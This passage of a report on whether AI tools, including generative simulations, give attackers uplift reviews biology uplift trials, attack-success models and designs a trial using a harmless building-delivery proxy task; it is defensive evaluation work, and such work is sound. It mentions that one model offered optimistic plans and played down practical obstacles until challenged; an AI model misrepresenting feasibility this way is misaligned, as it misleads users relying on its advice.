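|---|---|---|
| Ten steps | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Five steps | 31.3 | 5.9 |
| Ten steps, with weak actors improved to 60 per cent at each | 6.0 | 3.5 |

Halving the number of steps increases the weak actors' expected successes 32-fold but less than doubles the strong actors'. A modest improvement at every step has a similar, though smaller, effect. In the last row, weak actors still fail more than 99 per cent of the time, but they are so numerous that they carry out most of the successful attacks. START's figures fit the idea that simpler plots succeed more often. Among plotters it classed as definite or possible lone wolves, 63 per cent had some success, compared with 21 per cent of all plots. But a lone plotter who gives up is less likely to enter the data.

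Planners would usually still have to perform every step in reality, so a simulation would have to improve their performance at many steps to produce the effect in the last row. Sandberg and Nelson also find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest ones mostly determine who succeeds. Perfecting a step that people already get right 95 per cent of the time can raise the overall chance of success by only about a twentieth, but perfecting one with a 10 per cent chance could raise it tenfold. Evaluators should ask whether a simulation helps with the hardest steps or only with the easy ones.

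These results concern biological risk and follow from assumptions about how power is distributed, not from a count of real attackers. Sandberg and Nelson's model doesn't estimate the effect of practice, but it does show that who gains access to a tool can matter as much as how much it helps the average user.

### The case for concern

A simulation could increase the number of successful attacks without making any single attempt much more likely to succeed. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* models the risk from cyberattacks by multiplying the frequency of attacks by the chance of success and the harm each successful attack causes. It splits frequency into the number of actors and the number of attempts per actor, because AI might bring in new attackers or allow existing ones to try more often. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI policy research organisation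 GovAI, also starts with the number of people who have the intent and resources to attempt an attack, then estimates their success rates and the possible harm.

Suppose 100 planners each make one attempt at the original ten-stage operation, and about 11 succeed. If rehearsal persuades another 50 people to try, without making anyone more likely to succeed, about 16 will succeed. That increase is almost as large as the one from improving four stages for the original 100. If rehearsal both persuades the extra 50 to try and improves those four stages for everyone, about 26 will succeed.

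Easier rehearsal might lead more people to attempt attacks, and some of them might be more capable than those who attempt them now. Someone who has most of the necessary skills but no experienced colleague to practise with might gain enough from rehearsal to go ahead. Successful attacks could also do more harm, which the ten-stage model doesn't capture because it counts every success equally. START's definition of success has the same limitation, since it doesn't depend on how many people an attack hurt.

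A generated simulation might encourage more people to attempt attacks, but the published counts of plots can't show whether it would. Many people who try something in a game or simulation have no wish to do it in reality, so the number of users would be a very poor estimate of the number of attackers.

### Existing alternatives and better defences

The size of the increase also depends on how well planners could prepare without the simulation. Suppose existing games, videos or conversations with friends would already raise the chance of success at two of the four practised stages to 90 per cent. The baseline then rises from 10.7 to 13.6 per cent, and the simulation makes success 1.27 times as likely instead of 1.6 times.

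Defenders can also use simulations to practise recognising unusual situations, test whether organisations communicate properly or look for weaknesses in their own plans. They have some advantages over attackers because they can compare simulated results with records of real incidents, run exercises openly and reuse what they learn. In the ten-stage model, defenders could cancel the benefit an attacker gains from practising four stages by reducing the attacker's chance of success at one other stage from 80 to 50 per cent.

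In a single attempt, an attacker has to get through every stage, while defenders need to stop the attacker at only one. The common saying that defenders have to succeed every time and attackers only once applies across many attempts. If each attempt has a 10.7 per cent chance of success, five independent attempts have a 43 per cent chance of producing at least one success. If each has a 17.2 per cent chance, that rises to 61 per cent.

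Neither side's advantage is likely to last. Brian Jackson of RAND predicts in American City & County's *Designing systems to guard against terrorism* that terrorists will eventually find countermeasures to most defensive technologies, and he recommends that defenders develop several technologies so that another is ready when one stops working. A simulation might help attackers adapt faster, but only if it reproduced the defences accurately, and defenders can change those without telling anyone. Defenders' simulations have the same problem, because attackers can change their behaviour too.

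Access to the same tools could still shift the balance between attackers and defenders. A police force that buys a simulator has to find time to use it, and may need years to correct a weakness it discovers. An attacker might need to exploit only one weakness before then. To find out which side gains more, researchers would need to measure how much practice improves each side's performance on tasks where the two can affect each other's results.

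## What have trials of AI assistance found so far?

Researchers have measured how much AI systems help people with tasks that could matter to an attack, mostly in biology. In these human uplift studies, they usually assign participants at random to work with or without an AI system and compare the results. The trials described here tested chat assistants, so they bear on simulations only by analogy. Participants could also keep asking the assistant what to do next while they were being tested, whereas a surgeon who has practised in a simulator has to operate without it. A good result in these trials therefore doesn't mean that anyone learned a skill.

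The two most informative trials both gave beginners language models from around mid-2025. The models made no clear difference to how many beginners finished hands-on laboratory work in one trial, but made beginners about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems in the other.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest hands-on trial so far. Active Site, a US research nonprofit, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. Seventy-six could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

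The researchers tested whether beginners could do the kinds of work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used proxy tasks, which are harmless but require the same skills as a harmful task. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions and nobody to ask. They had 39 four-hour sessions and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

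The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, also gives the success rate for each task.

| Task | Internet and language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
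| Producing a low-risk virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with language models and five without completed the core tasks, so chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.759). Two more successes among those with language models would have put that group ahead.

The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. The group with language models succeeded about six days sooner on average, and the difference in success rates was close to significant (p = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025). But the researchers tested several tasks in two ways, so a single result at this level of significance is weak evidence.

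Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be a modest hindrance or a considerable help, though a benefit is more likely. They chose this analysis after the trial, which is a reason to trust it less than the main result.

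The group with language models also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with language models completed the step. Someone who never starts a task misses every step in it, so the 21 results are not independent and are weaker evidence than they seem. A more careful analysis put the probability of a real benefit at between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task. Language models probably helped beginners get started, but there is little sign that they helped them finish. For an attack planner who still fails, getting further would help only if it made a later attempt more likely to succeed.

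Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with access to language models came to find them less helpful, while people without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration may teach some laboratory skills better than reading text.

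People's ratings of the videos don't measure how much they learned from them, so the ratings are limited evidence for simulations, even though simulations can show things as well as describe them. A simulation would also have to improve on free videos, which are part of the baseline and show real people doing the real task.

Earlier hands-on studies were much smaller. In a pilot at the US Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a routine task with bacteria, some with an AI reasoning model and the others with only the internet. The results slightly favoured the group with the AI model, but ten people are too few to show whether the model helped.

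### Biology problems on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of biology problems related to biosecurity. Some were multiple-choice questions, and others were long programming or design problems that participants could spend up to 13 hours on. Participants with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

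It is hard to tell from a ratio like this how good the beginners became. For example, if people without language models got 5 per cent of the answers right, those with them would get about 21 per cent (these figures are invented). Zhang and colleagues also compared the beginners with experts on four sets of problems, and the beginners with language models did better than the experts on three. The experts could use the internet but not language models, and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have held them back.

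The study had only 57 participants. Ten people without a scientific background answered the shorter questions, alternating between working with and without language models. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, mostly did one long problem each. Alternating made it possible to compare people with themselves, but a few people provided many of the answers.

The language models often did better alone than the beginners using them. On a written question, a person can score well by copying a correct answer and can lose marks by changing it. Much of the measured uplift may therefore come from the models' own ability, which participants passed on imperfectly. This still helps if a task ends with a written answer, but in a laboratory people also have to carry out the advice and notice when it isn't working.

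The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) compares the two studies and infers that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The comparison supports this, but the laboratory trial also required participants to complete a long series of steps, while many of the computer problems ended with a single answer. As in the ten-stage model above, a tool can help a lot with individual steps while most attempts at the whole task still fail.

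### Was the laboratory trial too small?

Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8 per cent of people with only the internet to complete the core tasks, and 40.4 per cent of those with language models. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial therefore can't rule out that language models doubled people's chances of completing the core tasks, but it makes a very large effect unlikely. If the models had quadrupled those chances, about 20 people in the language-model group should have succeeded, and only four did. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, just below the range that Zhang and colleagues found for problems on a computer. Low statistical power may have hidden a modest benefit, but it doesn't explain why the two trials' results differ so much.

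### Did people use the models badly?

Participants in the laboratory trial had only four hours of training in using language models. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40 per cent never uploaded a photograph, even though the models could have commented on what was in front of them. METR (2026), a US organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives this as one reason why the trial might underestimate how much AI can help people. Users may need time to learn to use a model well, and other developers may need months to build better tools around it.

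If poor use were the main problem, people who used the models more should have done better. Hong and colleagues found no significant sign of this for growing cells, the only core task that enough people completed to make the comparison. But the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a benefit, and people may have asked for more help because they were struggling, which would hide one. The evidence for poor use is stronger on the computer problems, because the models did better alone than when beginners used them.

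### Was the models' advice wrong?

The best evidence on this comes from a reanalysis of the laboratory trial by SecureBio, a US biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND. The researchers read participants' conversations with the models and compared them with laboratory notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They looked closely at one core task, assembling DNA, which participants had to plan on a computer before doing anything by hand.

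Planning was harder than the original analysis had suggested. Of the 60 people with language models who began the task, 56 had requested the right materials but only 12 completed it, which had suggested that planning was easy and the manual work was hard. However, the notebooks showed that many people had requested a mixture of right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 of the 60 had a plan that could have worked. The 12 successes amount to 41 per cent of those 29, compared with 21 per cent of the 56 who had requested the right materials.

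Bad advice could therefore have made a large difference. If all 60 people had ended up with a workable plan and 41 per cent had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. That is almost a third of the group, compared with 18 per cent of the people who had only the internet. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who ended up with a workable plan may also have been more careful or capable in the laboratory.

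The pattern across tasks also suggests that the models' errors were an obstacle, in addition to participants' lack of physical skill. The largest difference in favour of language models was in growing cells, which depends on careful handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The group with language models had a lower success rate only in assembling DNA, the task that required the most analysis. If missing physical skill had been the only obstacle, the models should have helped most with analysis and least with manual work.

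Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better than the older models did. They conclude that a future trial could find more uplift. That is reasonable, but nobody has yet tested whether beginners would succeed more often with the corrected advice.

### How much did physical skill matter?

Physical skill still seems to have mattered. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 did not complete the task. Some may have run out of time or lacked knowledge that a better assistant could have supplied, so lack of manual skill may not explain all 17 failures.

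Beginners can sometimes do hands-on work. More than half of the participants with only the internet managed to grow cells, a task that people usually learn from a mentor. That was many more than Hong and colleagues had expected. Tacit knowledge is sometimes less of a barrier than experts assume, and people can gain some of it through repeated attempts with real materials. The participants had eight weeks of practice in a laboratory that someone else had equipped.

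### Why test scores are a poor guide

Before the trial, language models had done very well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. METR notes that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Anthropic reports that, within a year, its Claude models went from below the expert standard on such a test to well above it.

In these tests, an expert does much of what a beginner finds difficult by writing the question, choosing the relevant details and using the correct terms. In a laboratory, a beginner may not notice that anything has gone wrong, may leave out the detail that matters, and may not recognise a bad answer. A car mechanic might diagnose a fault from a precise description of the noise, but will give less useful advice to a driver who can say only that the car "sounds funny".

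More recent tests are designed to capture more of this difficulty. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 points in their research and asked them to choose the next step. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A user who can supply such hints may therefore get far more out of a model than one who can't.

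*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) found a similar weakness in tasks that require tacit knowledge or a sense of which approach an expert would consider best. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argued that existing tests may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images that scientists deal with every day. All three test AI models without a human user, so they can help explain the laboratory results but cannot measure uplift.

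### What forecasters had expected

The laboratory result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Before anyone knew the outcome, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the typical (median) forecasts for completing the core tasks.

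| Forecasters | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were furthest from the result, perhaps because people who have done something for years forget how hard it is for a beginner. There were only 17 virologists, so the difference between them and the other groups could be due to chance.

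The forecasters' clearest mistake was to expect far too many beginners to succeed. How wrong they were about uplift depends on how it is measured. Their median forecasts implied that language models would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points. The trial makes that very unlikely, since a rough calculation from its results gives a range from about ten points worse to seven points better. But the forecasts also implied that language models would make success 2.25 times as likely, and the trial was too small to rule that out.

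After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major disease outbreak caused by humans in 2028, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median estimate fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The forecasters thought the risk would roughly double if a repeat of the trial found that language models raised the success rate from 5 to 25 per cent. This suggests that they saw laboratory skill as one obstacle among several. These forecasts are judgements, and the trial provides no evidence about how often anyone would attempt an attack.

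### Exercises with experts

Experts are better able than beginners to catch an AI system's mistakes, and the main evidence on them comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish when they release a model. Trials by developers used to be rare. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial by only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Anthropic's trial compared groups of eight to ten people who spent up to two days writing a plan, either with the internet alone or with a version of Claude that had no safeguards.

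Anthropic included two uplift trials in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, a set of notes on that card, reports that experts who planned a virology task with the new model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete plan. In the second trial, reviewers found no plan that both relied heavily on the model and was likely to succeed. Experts in the first trial made more errors with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor, so either progress was uneven or the averages were imprecise.

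Later exercises relied more on opinion. For Anthropic's *System Card* on Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (insights that few people in the world could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2 (saves an expert meaningful time). Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

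The same card describes an exercise in which five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary disease. The two teams that included a specialist in plant diseases scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others. The plant disease specialists were still better at spotting technical problems the model had missed. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion said the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team worked without it, so the exercise could not test that belief.

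Mythos 5.1 also tended to offer optimistic plans and play down practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew how to question its advice caught more of its errors, while others left them in their plans. This pattern matches Hong and colleagues' explanation of why beginners in the laboratory got less from language models than the models' test scores suggested.

The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports similar exercises. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5 (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). In one scenario 13 of 16 participants said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in another 14 of 16 did. No plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model apparently saved a lot of time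 on reading and analysis, but nobody tested the 15-day estimate by repeating the work without it.

Other developers' recent evidence is similar. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that an OpenAI model gave experts meaningful help, though they still had to make up for its limited judgement. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three biology evaluations from OpenAI's November 2026 system card. All three test what the model can do alone, such as predicting whether an experiment will support a hypothesis.

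### Which results are out of date?

The trials by Active Site and by Zhang and colleagues both predate current models by more than a year. In the laboratory trial, participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. The figures of 5.2 and 6.6 per cent reflect what beginners could do in mid-2025, and the figure for language models may well be too low for late 2026.

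The later exercises in system cards used newer models, but they don't replace the laboratory trial because they tested experts and judged written plans, mostly without a comparison group. Rodriguez and colleagues' November 2026 reanalysis uses the same participant results from 2025. The September 2026 review also relied on the two older studies to compare digital and physical work.

Without newer hands-on results, developers have to decide how cautious to be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so the company applies extra safeguards. This is a precaution, since Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 the same way and says it is hard to be fully confident whether that model has reached this level.

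Active Site says it intends to repeat its trial. The first forecasts from Parry and colleagues' forecasters were too high. After seeing the first result, the forecasters expected 7 per cent of people with language models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11 per cent in 2030. They did not yet know how often wrong advice had left participants without a workable plan. If newer models reliably correct that advice, the later forecasts could be too low.

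## How should an evaluation measure the uplift from a simulation?

A trial of a simulation needs a different design from trials of chat assistants, because people practise in the simulation first and then do the real task without it. No one appears to have published such a trial of a generative world model by December 2026, but researchers who ran other human uplift studies have published much relevant advice.

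### A harmless task that people can do for real

Suppose evaluators borrow a college building for a few weekends and fill a storeroom with boxes of blankets and bottled water. Participants who have never been inside the building get 40 minutes to pick out the right five boxes, plan a route, find five rooms, hand over each box and fill in a delivery record. The task combines emergency logistics with navigating an unfamiliar building, and mistakes do no harm.

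Based on their pilot at Los Alamos, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) list five requirements for a proxy task in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. In order of importance, the task should be safe even if participants get it wrong, hard enough that few people succeed without AI, representative of a plausible threat, divided into segments, and objectively scored. People should be able to attempt each segment even if they failed the one before.

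The delivery task is safe, easy to score and easy to divide, but only partly representative of an attack. Like many operations, it requires people to plan, remember a layout and keep track of several things at once. However, it has no opponent, and the participants have nothing to hide. If a simulation helped with the task, that would show that simulations can teach those general skills, but not how often an attack would succeed.

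A negative result would have limits too. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running human uplift studies. One pointed out that researchers have to restrict a study to a particular way of doing something, so finding no uplift there doesn't rule it out for other ways. Evaluators would therefore need several proxy tasks that demand different skills.

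### Three ways to prepare

The evaluators would randomly assign each participant to one of three groups, all with two hours to prepare:

- **Ordinary resources:** a floor plan, photographs, the internet and a chatbot.
- **Engineered simulator:** the same resources, plus a walk-through model that engineers built from measurements of the building.
- **Generative simulation:** the same resources, plus a world model that generates the building from photographs.

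Comparing the generative simulation with ordinary resources measures the uplift, which is what the simulation adds to what people already have. All three groups need a chatbot because most people can now use one. If only the simulation groups had one, the trial would measure the combined effect of the chatbot and the simulation.

Comparing the engineered simulator with ordinary resources shows whether people can learn this task in a simulation at all. Without that comparison, a poor result for the generative simulation could mean either that the world model is inaccurate or that nobody learns the task on a screen.

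Comparing the two simulation groups shows how much it matters whether a model generated the simulated building from photographs or engineers made it from measurements. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving every group the same interface apart from the AI assistance, so both simulations should use the same screen, controls and session lengths. If one group had a headset and the other a laptop, the evaluators could not tell whether the headset or the model had made the difference.

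The table shows how evaluators might interpret four sets of results, using invented completion rates.

| Ordinary resources | Engineered simulator | Generative simulation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 70% | 69% | The generative simulation teaches the task about as well as the engineered one |
| 55% | 70% | 56% | Simulator practice can help, but the generated building is wrong in ways that matter |
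| 55% | 56% | 55% | Simulator practice adds little for this task, however accurate it is |
| 55% | 70% | 45% | The generative simulation causes negative transfer |

### What to measure

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends choosing a single main outcome before the trial starts, so that researchers can't try several and report the most striking one. For the delivery task, the main outcome could be whether a participant delivers all five boxes to the right rooms in time. Four other outcomes would help explain the result.

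| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Completion | All five deliveries correct within 40 minutes |
| Errors by stage | Wrong boxes, wrong turns, wrong rooms and missing records, counted separately |
| Unannounced contingency | Whether, and how quickly, the participant copes with an event nobody warned them about |
| Retention | The same measures several weeks later |
| Confidence gap | The participant's predicted chance of success, compared with the actual success rate |

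An assessor who knows which group a participant was in may judge that participant's errors more harshly or kindly. Hong and colleagues avoided this in their laboratory trial by giving participants code names and having two couriers mix the groups' samples before anyone assessed them. Assessors could score video recordings of participants in the building without knowing how each person had prepared. Two assessors should score some of the same recordings to check whether they agree.

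The contingency could come after the last delivery, when the participant finds that the corridor back to the storeroom is closed. If it came earlier, it would affect the main outcome, and the evaluators couldn't separate ordinary skill from the ability to adapt. To choose realistic events, the evaluators could ask the building's caretakers what usually goes wrong. They should include some events that the simulation can generate and some that it can't, and vary them between participants in case people warn one another.

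Retention is hard to measure because the first test also gives people practice in the real building. If everyone took the test twice, the groups might do equally well the second time because they had all learned from the first. A cleaner design would test half of each group the next day and the other half a month later, but each comparison would then have only half as many people.

To measure the confidence gap, evaluators would ask people just before the test how likely they are to succeed. If a group's average answer is 80 per cent and 60 per cent of them succeed, the group is overconfident by 20 percentage points. People's impressions of AI tools can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR study, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but thought the tools had sped them up (Bowley 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). Evaluators should report a change in confidence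 even if the success rate stays the same.

### Why scores inside the simulation can't be the result

Measuring how well people do in the generated building after practising there would not compare the groups fairly, although it would be much cheaper. The group with ordinary resources would have no practice scores, and if its members first used the simulation during a test, they would be learning the controls while everyone else was finding the rooms.

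People who had learned the simulation's errors would also score better when tested in it. Suppose the generated building has a staircase where the real one has a wall. Someone who remembers the staircase will finish quickly in the simulation but get lost in the real building. Testing everyone in the engineered simulator would not solve the problem, because one group would already have practised in it.

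Scores from the simulation are still worth keeping. If people who do well in the simulation also do well in the real building, evaluators may be able to use the scores to screen later versions of it. They would have to recheck that relationship whenever the model changed substantially.

### How many people would it take?

The number of participants depends on how large an effect the evaluators want to be able to detect. Let p₁ be the success rate without the simulation and p₂ the rate with it. The number of people needed in each group, n, is approximately:

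n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The figure 7.85 is based on two common choices, statistical power of 80 per cent and two-sided significance of 5 per cent. This power means that the trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. This significance level means that, if the simulation makes no difference, the trial has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding a benefit or a harm. Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests for their main comparisons, which can detect only a benefit. A trial of a simulation needs two-sided tests because practice can also make people perform worse.

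| Success without simulation | Success with simulation | People per group | People in three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 12% | 353 | 1,059 |
| 55% | 69% | 185 | 555 |

The 6 per cent is close to the completion rate for the core tasks in the laboratory trial, and the second row matches that trial's results for growing cells. Even the smaller trial would be much larger than most human uplift studies, since the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants.

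*Principles and Guidelines* recommends an even stricter standard for new claims about AI's effects, a significance threshold of 0.5 per cent instead of 5 per cent. This would raise the required group sizes to about 599 and 313. It would also make false alarms rarer, but missing a real effect may be the worse mistake when testing whether a system is dangerous. With 185 people per group, the chance of detecting a rise from 55 to 69 per cent is 80 per cent at the 5 per cent threshold, but only about 50 per cent at the stricter one. Evaluators who can't recruit more people would do better to report the likely range of the effect than to rely on either threshold.

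A large trial might still be affordable because the task is short. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and its 153 participants together spent about 23,000 hours in the laboratory. If each of 555 people needed four hours to prepare for and take the delivery test, the total would be 2,220 hours.

### How difficult should the task be?

Romero-Severson and colleagues want a task that few or no people can complete without AI, because a trial can't detect much improvement if most people already succeed without it. The task in their pilot was too easy. They suggest making such tasks harder with time limits, missing supplies or mislabelled samples.

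Active Site's laboratory trial had the opposite problem, because so few people completed the whole sequence. It could detect differences more easily on individual tasks, where success rates were closer to 50 per cent.

Which approach is better depends on the size of the effect. If a simulation raised the success rate from 1 to 20 per cent, a trial could detect the effect with about 40 people per group. If it raised the rate only from 1 to 2 per cent, the trial would need more than 2,300 per group. For a modest effect, a task that about half the people can do is far more informative. For example, detecting a doubling of the odds of success would take about 435 people per group if 6 per cent succeed without the simulation, but only about 133 if half do.

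The evaluators should therefore test the delivery task on a few dozen people first and adjust the time limit until about half of those with ordinary resources finish. This doesn't guarantee that about half will finish in the full study, since Hong and colleagues also ran pilot tests and still overestimated how many people would finish.

### Measuring each stage

Evaluators can also get more information from each participant by scoring the stages separately and combining the results in one statistical model. The saving depends on how closely one person's results at different stages resemble each other. Let m be the number of stages and ρ (rho) the correlation between a person's results at any two of them. If the simulation helps equally at every stage, the number of people needed is:

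n for all stages together = n for one stage × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

With five stages and a correlation of 0.3, the trial would need 185 × 2.2 / 5, or about 81 people per group. If everyone who passed one stage passed them all, the correlation would be 1 and the extra measurements would not reduce the number of people needed.

The simulation probably wouldn't help equally at every stage. It might teach people where the rooms are without helping them pick the right boxes. The hierarchical model Hong and colleagues used allows for this. It estimates the effect at each stage partly from that stage's results and partly from the others, so an extreme result based on few people moves towards the average. Evaluators who expect few people to finish can specify such a model in advance.

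The pass rate at each stage can mislead if people have to pass one stage to reach the next. Suppose each group contains 50 skilled and 50 unskilled people. Without the simulation, only the skilled people pass the first stage. With it, everyone does. At the second stage, the simulation makes no difference, and 80 per cent of skilled and 40 per cent of unskilled people pass. The pass rate among those who reach the second stage is then 80 per cent without the simulation and 60 per cent with it, so the simulation appears to make people worse at the second stage.

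Counting everyone who started avoids this error, because 40 of 100 people pass both stages without the simulation and 60 of 100 pass with it. Another solution is Romero-Severson and colleagues' segmented design, in which a participant who picks the wrong boxes would get the right ones before moving on, so that everyone attempts every stage. But this also removes the effect of early mistakes on later stages, so some participants should do the whole task without correction.

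### Should evaluators test hypotheses at all?

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies because people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather collect a detailed record of what people did, including the number and type of mistakes at each stage, and treat observers' notes as being as important as the numbers.

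Observation in their pilot revealed that an early version of the chatbot, which could see and hear, often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A success rate would not have revealed this. In the delivery trial, evaluators could save every generated scene and compare it with the participant's route. If someone searched for a staircase that existed only in their simulation, the saved scenes would show how the practice had misled them.

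Because people differ, evaluators should assign participants to groups at random and recruit more of them. Without a comparison, observers might see participants make good use of a simulation and not realise that others did just as well with a floor plan. Evaluators can report the estimated effect and the range of values that fit the data, which is more informative than a verdict of "uplift" or "no uplift".

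Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest a rule of thumb for the minimum size of the group with AI, which is one divided by the chance that an attacker would stop using the AI system after a failure. For a determined attacker with a 1 per cent chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people, so that evaluators can observe successes that occur about 1 per cent of the time. However, a group of 100 has only a 63 per cent chance of including at least one such success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A 95 per cent chance would take about 300 people. It is also unclear why the chance of giving up should match the frequency of success.

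### Models that change during the trial

Several practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that an AI system can change during a study without warning. One had seen a model start refusing more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. Evaluators need the developer to keep one version available until the trial ends. They should also repeat a few standard tests of the simulation every week to detect any changes that still occur.

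Even a fixed version of a world model may generate a different building for each person. Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, gives the example of a user who turns a corner in a generated castle and comes back to find an extra tower. Two participants who start from the same photograph could therefore practise in buildings with different corridors. The trial could still measure the average effect of having access to the model, which is what matters for uplift. But evaluators would need to save each session to find out whether people with more accurate buildings did better.

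### Baselines that shift

The resources people ordinarily use also change. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a new study in which programmers did some tasks with AI and others without it. Many did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent said they had withheld some tasks from the study for that reason. METR concluded that its results probably understated the benefit of AI, because programmers had left out the tasks where they expected it to help most.

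The delivery trial would avoid part of this problem because the evaluators choose the task and nobody has to give up their usual chatbot. But the evaluators would still have to decide which tools count as ordinary. If generated simulations became as common as online maps, a group without them would no longer have the tools people normally use.

Updating the baseline with each new model can hide a large cumulative increase in success. Suppose 20 per cent of people succeed with ordinary resources, and each of three new models raises the rate by ten points over the model before it. Each trial would show an uplift of only ten points, although overall success had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. One of Paskov and colleagues' practitioners called this a "boiling frog" problem. Evaluators could make the total increase visible by reporting success rates as well as differences, or by including a small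 group in every trial that uses no AI.

### Cheating, expectations and practice with AI

Participants with ordinary resources might try a similar simulation at home or ask someone from another group about the building. If a fifth of them got the full benefit this way, a real difference of 14 percentage points would look like 11, and the trial would need about 286 people per group instead of 185. Holding the preparation and test on the same day, on computers that block other AI tools, would leave little opportunity to cheat. Practitioners also suggest letting people admit after the test that they broke the rules, without losing their payment.

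The main analysis should keep all participants in the group they were assigned to, even if they cheated. If evaluators removed those who cheated, they might remove the most determined participants from only one group. They can report a second analysis without the cheaters to show how much the results change.

Participants' expectations could also affect the result. They will know whether they practised in a simulation, and those who did may try harder because they expect it to help. Evaluators can reduce this effect by not telling the two simulation groups which kind they have, although some people will guess. Bonuses for success would motivate everyone to try, but Paskov and colleagues note that bonuses also give people a reason to cheat.

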